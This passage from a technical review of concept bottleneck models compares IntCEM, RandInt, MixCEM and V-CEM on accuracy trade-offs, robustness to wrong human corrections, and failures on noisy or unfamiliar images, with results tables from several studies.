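| 5 | 76.20 | 89.63 | 70.39 | 92.70 | 38.09 | 88.25 |
| CEM, no rollout loss | 79.00 | 94.46 | 75.52 | 94.65 | 31.04 | 85.28 |

On both bird tasks, going from 0.1 to 1 barely changes label accuracy. Going from 1 to 5 lowers it by 1.8 points on complete CUB and 4.3 on incomplete CUB. Concept AUC on complete CUB falls at both steps, so it shows the decline earlier than label accuracy does.

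Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' explanation, that the model comes to depend on corrections, fits the bird results but not the CelebA results, where a heavier weight improved both label and concept accuracy.

A simpler explanation is that the losses compete, since the rollout loss also changes the concept vectors. Raising λ_roll while the other weights stay fixed gives the concept and label losses less influence over those vectors. The vectors may then lose useful detail on CUB, even if the rollout loss improves them on CelebA. Blocking the rollout loss from the encoder, as Verghese and colleagues did with the monotonic loss for concept estimates, would test this. If uncorrected accuracy recovered at λ_roll = 5, competition in the encoder would be the more likely cause.

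### Training time

On CUB, one pass through the training data took 64.9 seconds for IntCEM, 59% longer than the 40.8 seconds for the CEM. IntCEM also needed more passes, averaging 224 to the CEM's 174, although both counts varied widely between runs. Multiplying the averages gives a training time of about 4.0 hours for IntCEM and 2.0 for the CEM on the 2023 paper's hardware. Training three versions to choose λ_roll raises IntCEM's total to about 12 hours per seed.

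The network is hardly larger, with 26.0 million parameters instead of 25.7 million. The extra time comes from simulating the sequences of corrections. The full-correction loss requires no sequence and takes much less time to compute.

### Is there a trade-off for the other methods?

The next table lists accuracy without correction for the other ways of training on corrections or true concept values. Each row compares a model with its own baseline, and the set-ups differ too much to compare accuracies between rows.

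| Change in training | Model and task | Baseline (%) | After the change (%) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent instead of joint training | CBM on probabilities, CUB | 74.95 | 60.25 | The label loss no longer trains the encoder |
| RandInt | CEM, CUB | No exact figure | Slightly lower at high probabilities | Most concepts keep their estimates at the usual setting |
| Full-correction loss | Hybrid CBM, CUB with 50 concepts | 77.94 | 78.21 | The ordinary label loss still trains the uncorrected model |
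| Monotonic loss, added to the full-correction loss | Hybrid CBM, CUB with 50 concepts | 78.21 | 78.11 | A heavy penalty competes slightly with the label loss |
| Full-correction loss | Res-SCBM, incomplete CUB | 64.43 | 68.20 | The loss also trains the residual units |
| Random corrections | Post-hoc stochastic CBM, CUB | 68.40 | 68.20 | The original CBM stays frozen |

The large accuracy loss comes from independent training, which replaces the ordinary objective instead of adding to it. The other methods still train on the model's own estimates, and their measured effects on accuracy range from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of almost four. The 0.2-point loss in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* is too small to matter for most uses, even if more training runs confirmed it.

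The monotonic loss lowered accuracy by only 0.10 points, but the effect appears real because the 95% interval, averaged over 80 concept sets, was 0.04 to 0.16. IntCEM's drop in accuracy on incomplete CUB is larger and also hard to attribute to random variation between seeds. The evidence supports a real trade-off for some methods and tasks, usually of less than one point at sensible settings, but not a general rule that a model has to lose uncorrected accuracy to become receptive to corrections.

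### Independent comparisons

Lai and colleagues ran the closest independent test of IntCEM. They trained IntCEM and a matched CEM on breast-ultrasound images and on CUB, using random replacements at a probability of 0.25 for both models. They compared the models by label loss instead of accuracy and got opposite results on the two datasets.

On the BUS-BRA ultrasound dataset, the models classified lesions as benign or malignant using six groups of concepts. Over four data splits and six seeds, the uncorrected loss was 0.68 for IntCEM and 0.98 for the CEM. After partial corrections, IntCEM's loss was 0.31 lower than the CEM's, but 0.30 of that gap existed before any correction.

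This is a large advantage over a weak baseline. Giving each diagnosis a probability of one half would produce a loss of 0.69. The CEM's loss was higher than that, and IntCEM's was only slightly lower. A loss as high as the CEM's usually means that a model is confident when it is wrong, so recalibrating the CEM might remove much of the gap between the two. The concept predictions were also poor, since always giving the most common answer would have been more accurate for every group of concepts.

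On CUB, Lai and colleagues used ten sets of 50 concepts and three seeds. IntCEM's uncorrected loss was slightly higher, at 0.662 compared with 0.646, which agrees with its slightly worse uncorrected performance in the 2023 results. But its loss was also 0.012 higher on average after partial corrections, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.023, so in this set-up IntCEM had no benefit under correction to make up for the higher uncorrected loss.

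Several choices by Lai and colleagues may explain the result. They kept the image network frozen, so IntCEM's losses could not improve it. They also corrected concepts one at a time instead of in groups, and their concept sets were less complete than the standard set of 112. The result doesn't overturn the large gains of 2023, but it shows that they may not carry over to someone who trains only the last layers of a model.

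Lai and colleagues also tested whether IntCEM responds better to corrections regardless of its starting prediction, and found that neither model responded better in general. They took the change in label scores that a correction caused in each model, scaled the changes so that both models did equal harm on the data used for fitting, and added them to the same uncorrected prediction. On the ultrasound images, each model's changes worked better from its own starting prediction. On CUB, the differences were negligible.

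Galliamov and colleagues, another separate group, measured IntCEM's uncorrected accuracy at 75.9% on CUB, 88.4% on AwA2 and 86.9% on the aPY object photographs. IntCEM was well ahead of their joint CBMs on CUB and aPY, and slightly ahead on AwA2. An autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts one after another, matched or slightly beat IntCEM, at 76.1%, 88.4% and 87.3%. These results confirm that IntCEM is competitive without corrections. They don't show how much its training lowers uncorrected accuracy, if at all, because the comparison has no CEM with the same architecture.

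There is even less independent evidence on RandInt. Outside groups have used random replacement in other designs, such as the post-hoc stochastic CBM and the brain-tumour model of Tarek and colleagues, but the direct comparisons of CEMs with and without RandInt come from its inventors. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, which tested it later, shares several authors with the original paper.

Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the papers that introduced RandInt, IntCEM, the full-correction loss, the monotonic loss and Res-SCBM, so much of the evidence shares code, baselines and evaluation practices. This overlap is no reason to distrust the results, and Lai and colleagues reproduced the path results for the monotonic loss.

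Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird dataset CUB, more than three times as many as used any other dataset. They list noisy, missing and subjective concept labels among its problems, and point out that correcting its concepts has no clear practical purpose. All of the 2023 experiments on IntCEM's correction probability, sequence length and end-of-sequence weight used CUB, so the recommended settings are mainly for recognising birds.

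## Wrong corrections and unfamiliar inputs

RandInt, the full-correction loss and IntCEM all take corrections from the training labels and apply them to training images. During training, corrected concepts are therefore always right, and the encoder processes only familiar kinds of image. In use, people sometimes make wrong corrections, and some images look unlike the training data. Training on corrections can make a model more vulnerable to wrong ones, and the image details that make CEMs accurate can become harmful on unfamiliar images.

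### False corrections to IntCEM

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave trained models the wrong values for a growing number of concept groups on CUB, incomplete CUB and CelebA. IntCEM's accuracy fell sharply after a handful of false corrections, and it fell further when IntCEM's own policy chose the concepts than when they came in random order. CEMs lost less accuracy, but they tested CEMs only in random order. They reported these results in plots, not tables.

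They attribute this to IntCEM's loss, which rewards the model for following corrections on the assumption that every correction is true. In their 2022 experiments, CEMs were somewhat more robust to false corrections than other CBMs, perhaps because the vectors carry enough information from the image to offset a mistake. But CEMs with RandInt also train only on true values, so IntCEM differs from them in how much it trains on corrections.

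In both models, a false correction gives the label predictor an input that simulated corrections never produce. If a person wrongly says that a brown wing is black, the label predictor receives the full "present" vector for "black wing", computed from a photograph of a brown-winged bird. In training, a correction selects that vector only for birds with black wings.

False corrections also tend to be large. Suppose a concept is present and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. A true correction raises the mixing weight by 0.1, while a false one lowers it by 0.9. Since most concept estimates are right, most false corrections overturn a good estimate. The learned policy probably adds to the damage because it favours concepts that strongly affect the label, and a false answer about one of these does more harm.

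### Why receptiveness and resistance conflict

How far a model should follow an answer depends on how reliable the person is. Let p be the model's probability that a concept is present, and suppose that the person is right with probability h, whatever the image shows. If the person answers "present", the odds that the concept really is present become

p / (1 − p) × h / (1 − h)

The table converts these odds into probabilities:

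| Model's estimate | Person right 60% of the time | 80% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |

An ordinary correction sets the value to 1 in every case, which is right only in the last column. If the model's estimate is 0.1 and the person is right 80% of the time, the concept is probably absent even after the person says "present". A model that responds this cautiously is less affected by wrong corrections, but it wastes much of the help from someone who is always right. The model can't respond well to both people without information about who is answering.

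A CEM's mixing weight can take any value between 0 and 1, so a builder could insert 0.31 in this case instead of 1, without retraining the model. The builder would need well-calibrated concept estimates and a measurement of the person's accuracy on each concept. The formula also gives an answer too much weight if the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes, for example because the wing is blurred.

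### Mistakes by people and language models

The user studies by Bogani and colleagues give some idea of how often real corrections are wrong. In the email study, participants changed 22% of the wrong concept values and 9% of the right ones. In the bird study, as already mentioned, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. Changing a right yes-or-no value always makes it wrong, so even a low rate of such changes can add many errors when most values are right.

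For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 concept values wrong. At the rates from the bird study, people would fix 33 of these errors and introduce 45 new ones. At the rates from the email study, they would fix 22 and introduce 81. Corrections would reduce concept errors only if the model got more than about 13% of values wrong at the bird study's rates, or about 29% at the email study's rates.

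These estimates are rough. Some email concepts, such as "time pressure", are subjective, so a participant who disagreed with the annotation wasn't necessarily mistaken. Participants may also have changed some values to see what the model would do. The models in these studies used independent training, so the results show how people behave but not how a model trained with RandInt or IntCEM would respond.

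Skirzyński and colleagues tested models trained on random corrections with three sources of answers. One source was always right, and one was a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept. The third was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from 2025, which looked at a sharper version of each image and was also right about 80% of the time overall. The table gives label accuracy in per cent on the robot task with the seven relevant concepts, averaged over ten seeds:

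| Model | No corrections | Up to one concept: perfect / expert / language model | All concepts: perfect / expert / language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM with RandInt | 84.2 | 87.8 / 85.4 / 82.3 | 89.2 / 84.6 / 82.1 |
| Probabilistic CBM with random corrections | 86.8 | 87.2 / 85.4 / 82.9 | 90.2 / 84.3 / 82.3 |
| Independent CBM | 84.5 | 91.8 / 88.6 / 83.9 | 92.0 / 86.0 / 83.6 |

When every concept could be corrected, the CEM gained 5.0 points from perfect answers but only 0.4 from the expert. The probabilistic CBM became less accurate with either imperfect source. Raising the limit on expert corrections from one concept to three lowered its accuracy from 85.4% to 82.9%. Neither model handled mistakes better than the independent CBM.

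The language model did worse than the expert because its mistakes were concentrated on one concept, whether a robot had knees. It was right about this only half the time, and this was also the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the knee answers between the two sources, the independent CBM's results with each almost exactly swapped too. Builders should therefore measure the accuracy of the people or software supplying corrections separately for each concept, especially the concepts the CBM gets wrong most often. A newer language model might recognise knees more reliably but could have a similar weakness on another concept.

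### Learning when a person is worth asking

The deferring CBM proposed by Pugnana and colleagues avoids some false corrections by not asking for them. As described earlier, each concept predictor can answer "present", "absent" or "defer". To train it, a builder needs a record of the person's own answers on the training data, including the mistakes. Training then has four steps:

1. Train an image network to predict the concepts or the label, then freeze it.
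2. For each training example, compare the person's answer for each concept with the true value.
3. Train a separate predictor for each concept on the frozen network's output, using the deferral loss.
4. Train the label predictor on true concept values, with its own option to defer.

Let d, between 0 and 1, be the price of deferring, and let q stand for the predicted probabilities of the three outputs. The loss for one concept is

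−log q(true value) − (1 − d) log q(defer), if the person is right

−log q(true value) − d [log q(present) + log q(absent)], if the person is wrong

The second line pushes probability away from "defer" whenever the person made a mistake. The price changes the best proportion of outputs for present, absent and defer, given earlier as p : (1 − p) : h, to

p + d(1 − h) : (1 − p) + d(1 − h) : (1 − d)h

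"Defer" is the largest of the three when

h > m + d

where m is the larger of p and 1 − p, or the model's own chance of being right. The model therefore asks only when the person's advantage is greater than the price. If the person is right 80% of the time and the model 70%, the model defers at a price of 0.05 but not at 0.15.

Pugnana and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 concepts, too few to distinguish some classes, such as deer and cats. The human class labels came from real annotators, while the answers about concepts were simulated and always correct. With no penalty for deferring, the system was 98.4% accurate, and the model predicted 81.6% of the labels itself. Accuracy was 91.9% when the model could defer only labels and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts. With a penalty of 0.5, the full system's accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as an ordinary CBM's.

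On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues sampled the simulated person's concept answers according to how certain the original annotators had been, so the answers could be wrong. The simulated person always knew the species. When the penalty for deferring was 0.05 or less, the system deferred almost every label to the person, so its accuracy was close to 100%. As the penalty rose from 0.10 to 0.50, the share of labels decided by the model rose from 74.6% to 88.9%. Over this range, deferring concepts as well as labels made no significant difference to label accuracy. They conclude that asking people about concepts has no advantage when their answers may be wrong.

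To illustrate how deferral can still help, the paper gives a single chosen example, a photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass. The model deferred five of the 112 concepts, and the answers changed its prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

The protection also ends once the person has answered, because the label predictor was trained on true concept values and treats every answer as correct. The loss also assumes that one person answers with a constant level of skill, and it penalizes a question about a wing as much as a question about the species, although the wing question is usually much easier.

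### Including false values in training

A model could also learn directly from wrong concept values. Energy-based CBMs do this to a small extent. In the version Skirzyński and colleagues tested, training flips 20% of the concept values in 20% of the examples, or 4% of all values, before using them to learn how concepts relate to the label.

This did not clearly make the model more resistant to mistakes. When every concept could be corrected, replacing perfect answers with those of the 80%-accurate expert lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for the energy-based CBM, 4.6 for the CEM, 5.9 for the probabilistic CBM and 6.0 for the independent CBM. These results are weak evidence against training on false values in general, because the flips were much rarer than the expert's mistakes and the energy-based model differs from the others in many ways.

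A more direct approach would be to change RandInt so that it sometimes inserts the opposite of the true value, at the rate people get that concept wrong. In a CEM, the label predictor could then learn to compare the answer with the evidence in the vector. This would probably weaken its response to true corrections, for the reason given above. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest adding error-correcting mechanisms and modelling human uncertainty as future work on IntCEM.

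With any training method, two validation curves will show most of the problem, one using true answers and the other using answers flipped at the rate measured for real users. If the second curve falls below its starting point, corrections do more harm than good at that error rate, even if the first curve rises steeply.

### Leakage poisoning

A true correction can also fail when the image is unlike the training data, a failure that *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* calls leakage poisoning. Both of a CEM's vectors for a concept may then be unfamiliar. A correction can only choose between them, so the label predictor may receive an unfamiliar vector even though the concept is right.

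The earlier worked example of RandInt shows this. Training had moved the "present" vector to (1.73, 1.27), and the label predictor was right when the first coordinate was larger than the second. Suppose noise in a photograph shifts the vector to (1.33, 1.67). Even when a person correctly confirms that the concept is present, the score is −0.34 and the answer is wrong.

A plain CBM doesn't have this problem once every concept is corrected. Each correction inserts a constant, so the label predictor receives the same input whether the photograph is clean or noisy. In the paper's tests, plain CBMs reached the same accuracy on clean and noisy images once all concepts had their true values, while CEMs remained far less accurate on the noisy ones. The noise added random black and white specks to at most 10% of each image's channels, which was mild enough for a person to still read the concepts.

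Skirzyński and colleagues found a related failure without any noise. Their robots had ten types of foot, but only six appeared in training, each with its own concept. For a robot with an unfamiliar foot, all six concepts are absent, so correcting them adds nothing. The CEM's vectors still encoded whether the foot was flat or pointed, which was what mattered for the label. A simple classifier trained on the vectors of these unfamiliar robots recovered this almost perfectly, but one trained on familiar robots was right on the unfamiliar ones only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the seed. The CEM's own label predictor had the same difficulty, with 90% to 91% accuracy on familiar feet and 71% to 83% on unfamiliar ones.

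These failures bear out the critics' worry that leaked information may not hold up on new kinds of image.

### MixCEM reduces image details when the model is uncertain

MixCEM, the model in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, divides each concept vector into a fixed part and an image-dependent part. The fixed vectors g⁺ and g⁻ are the same for every image. The residual vectors r⁺ and r⁻ come from the image. The full vector for "present" is

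v⁺ = g⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺

and the vector for "absent" has the same form. H(p) is the entropy of the concept estimate in bits, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. An estimate of 0.97 keeps about 81% of the residual, and an estimate of 0.6 keeps only 3%. The idea depends on the observation that concept estimates tend to be less certain on noisy images. A correction changes the weight in the mixture but not this factor, which still uses the model's own estimate.

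Suppose g⁺ in the example is (1.6, 1.4) and noise makes the residual (−0.27, +0.27). If the model's estimate is 0.6, almost all of the residual disappears and the score after a correction is +0.18, which gives the right answer. If the model were still 97% certain, most of the residual would remain and the score would be −0.24. MixCEM therefore offers little protection when the model is confident on an unfamiliar image.

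Each training step works as follows:

1. The network computes the residual vectors and estimates each concept from the fixed and residual vectors together.
2. RandInt replaces some of the estimates with their true values.
3. The code removes some residual vectors at random, so that the label predictor learns to work without them.
4. It scales the remaining residuals by certainty, mixes the vectors and computes the label loss.
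5. It runs the label predictor again on the fixed vectors alone, selected by the true concept values, and computes a second label loss.
6. The optimiser minimises both label losses and the concept loss, each with its own weight.

A step after training recalibrates the concept probabilities on validation data so that the entropy better reflects the model's real uncertainty. At inference, the model averages its predictions over 50 random choices of which residuals to remove.

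The second label loss is like the full-correction loss but allows no information from the image. Training with it kept MixCEM responsive to corrections even when the concept loss had a weight of zero.

Without corrections, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM on familiar images. These are the means over three seeds, in per cent:

| Task | CEM | IntCEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.67 | 73.33 | 76.54 |
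| Incomplete CUB | 74.42 | 72.61 | 74.54 |
| AwA2 | 91.07 | 89.52 | 89.94 |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 90.12 | 88.65 | 88.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.05 | 78.48 | 78.64 |
| CelebA | 34.89 | 36.93 | 35.58 |

IntCEM trailed the CEM by 3.3 points on CUB here, compared with about one point in the 2023 experiments. MixCEM matched or beat IntCEM when both received corrections on familiar images, and it took less time to train.

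The differences were larger on noisy images. With corrections, the paper reports that MixCEM's biggest improvements were about 48% over the CEM and 41% over IntCEM, both on the nine-concept version of AwA2. IntCEM did better than the CEM, so training on corrections may offer some protection against noise, but not enough. Without corrections, noise still greatly reduced MixCEM's accuracy, which was 29.69% on incomplete CUB with 5% noise, compared with 24.08% for the CEM.

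MixCEM also did better under blurring, lower resolution and other changes, including a switch from handwritten digits to photographs of coloured digits. In another test, the background of each bird photograph revealed the species during training but not in the test images. When the concept list was incomplete and every concept on it was corrected, MixCEM's accuracy was more than ten points higher than IntCEM's.

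The paper also proposes a useful minimum standard. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as a classifier that receives only those concepts' true values, not the image. If it is less accurate, using information from the image lowers its accuracy overall. On noisy images, MixCEM met this standard except on CIFAR-10 and over a short stretch of the CelebA curve. A builder can approximate the reference classifier by training a small network on true concept values while randomly hiding some of them.

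MixCEM can also use IntCEM's training sequences and policy. On noisy CUB images, the combined model, MixIntCEM, had the best intervention curves of the models tested when its own policy chose the questions. IntCEM was sometimes still better on familiar images with a complete concept list.

### V-CEM replaces the whole vector

*V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) handles corrections more simply. It represents each concept with a vector that depends on the image until someone corrects that concept. The correction then replaces the entire vector with a fixed one, μ⁺ for "present" or μ⁻ for "absent", so no detail from the image remains in it.

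For this to work, the ordinary vectors have to stay close enough to the fixed ones that the label predictor can use both. For each concept, the network therefore outputs a mean vector m and a variance σ² for each coordinate, and the code draws the concept's vector from that distribution. The training objective is

concept loss + 0.1 × label loss + 0.05 × matching loss

with a matching loss for each concept of

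½ [ ‖m − μ‖² + Σ (σ² − 1 − log σ²) ]

where μ is the fixed vector for the concept's value. The first term pulls the mean towards the fixed vector, and the second pulls each variance towards 1. The matching loss resembles the penalty in minimal CBMs, except that V-CEM learns its targets. Without the matching loss, V-CEM behaves like a CEM, and as its weight grows, the model becomes more like a plain CBM.

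Training also uses RandInt with probability 0.25, starting after the first few passes through the data. Each random replacement inserts μ⁺ or μ⁻, as a real correction would.

De Santis and colleagues compared V-CEM with CEMs and plain CBMs, all trained with RandInt, on three image tasks and two sets of reviews. Without corrections, V-CEM was 73.1% accurate at adding two handwritten digits, and the CEM was 69.8% accurate. On a face task, both reached 64.5%, while the better of two plain CBMs reached 51.0%. V-CEM was half a percentage point behind the CEM on restaurant reviews and about a point ahead on film reviews.

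They then blended random noise into the inputs and corrected only the concepts that each model had got wrong. These corrections hardly helped the CEM, but they improved V-CEM about as much as the plain CBMs. V-CEM also responded better to corrections than a probabilistic CBM on every task except film reviews. They tested no other kind of unfamiliar input. Every model also used features from a frozen pre-trained network, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to a network trained end to end.

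V-CEM's protection has a drawback when the concept list is incomplete. If a person supplies every concept on the list, the label predictor receives only fixed vectors, with no image details to make up for the concepts it omits. MixCEM keeps some of those details when its estimates are certain, so it may be the better choice if most images are familiar and the list omits many relevant concepts. The V-CEM experiments do not include MixCEM.

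### When "present" and "absent" become nearly the same

A concept's two fixed vectors are useful only if they differ. Skirzyński and colleagues found that they can become almost identical in a probabilistic CBM, which also replaces a corrected concept's image-based vector with a fixed one. The fixed vectors are trained to match the model's concept detector. If the detector can't recognise a concept, any difference between the two vectors leads to confident guesses that are often wrong, so the concept loss is lower when the vectors are nearly the same. A correction then has almost no effect on the label.

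The problem was clearest in a task where the label depended on three concepts, two of which the detector predicted no better than chance. One type of robot made up 87.5% of the data, and the probabilistic CBM predicted that type every time. Allowing one perfect correction per robot left its accuracy at 87.5%, and correcting all the concepts raised it only to 91.6%. For a CEM, the same corrections raised accuracy from 86.4% to 93.2% and then to 95.9%. (These are averages over four seeds.)

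Both models were trained with random corrections at a probability of 0.25. But the CEM's label loss also trains the vectors that a correction selects, so those vectors can differ in ways that matter for the label even when the detector fails. In the probabilistic CBM, the fixed vectors are trained only for concept detection. MixCEM's second label loss trains its fixed vectors directly, and RandInt should do the same for V-CEM.

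To check for this failure, a builder can set each concept to "present" and then to "absent" on validation images and compare the label scores. If the scores barely change for a concept that should matter, the two vectors have probably collapsed. The concepts to check first are those the encoder predicts worst, because they most need human correction.
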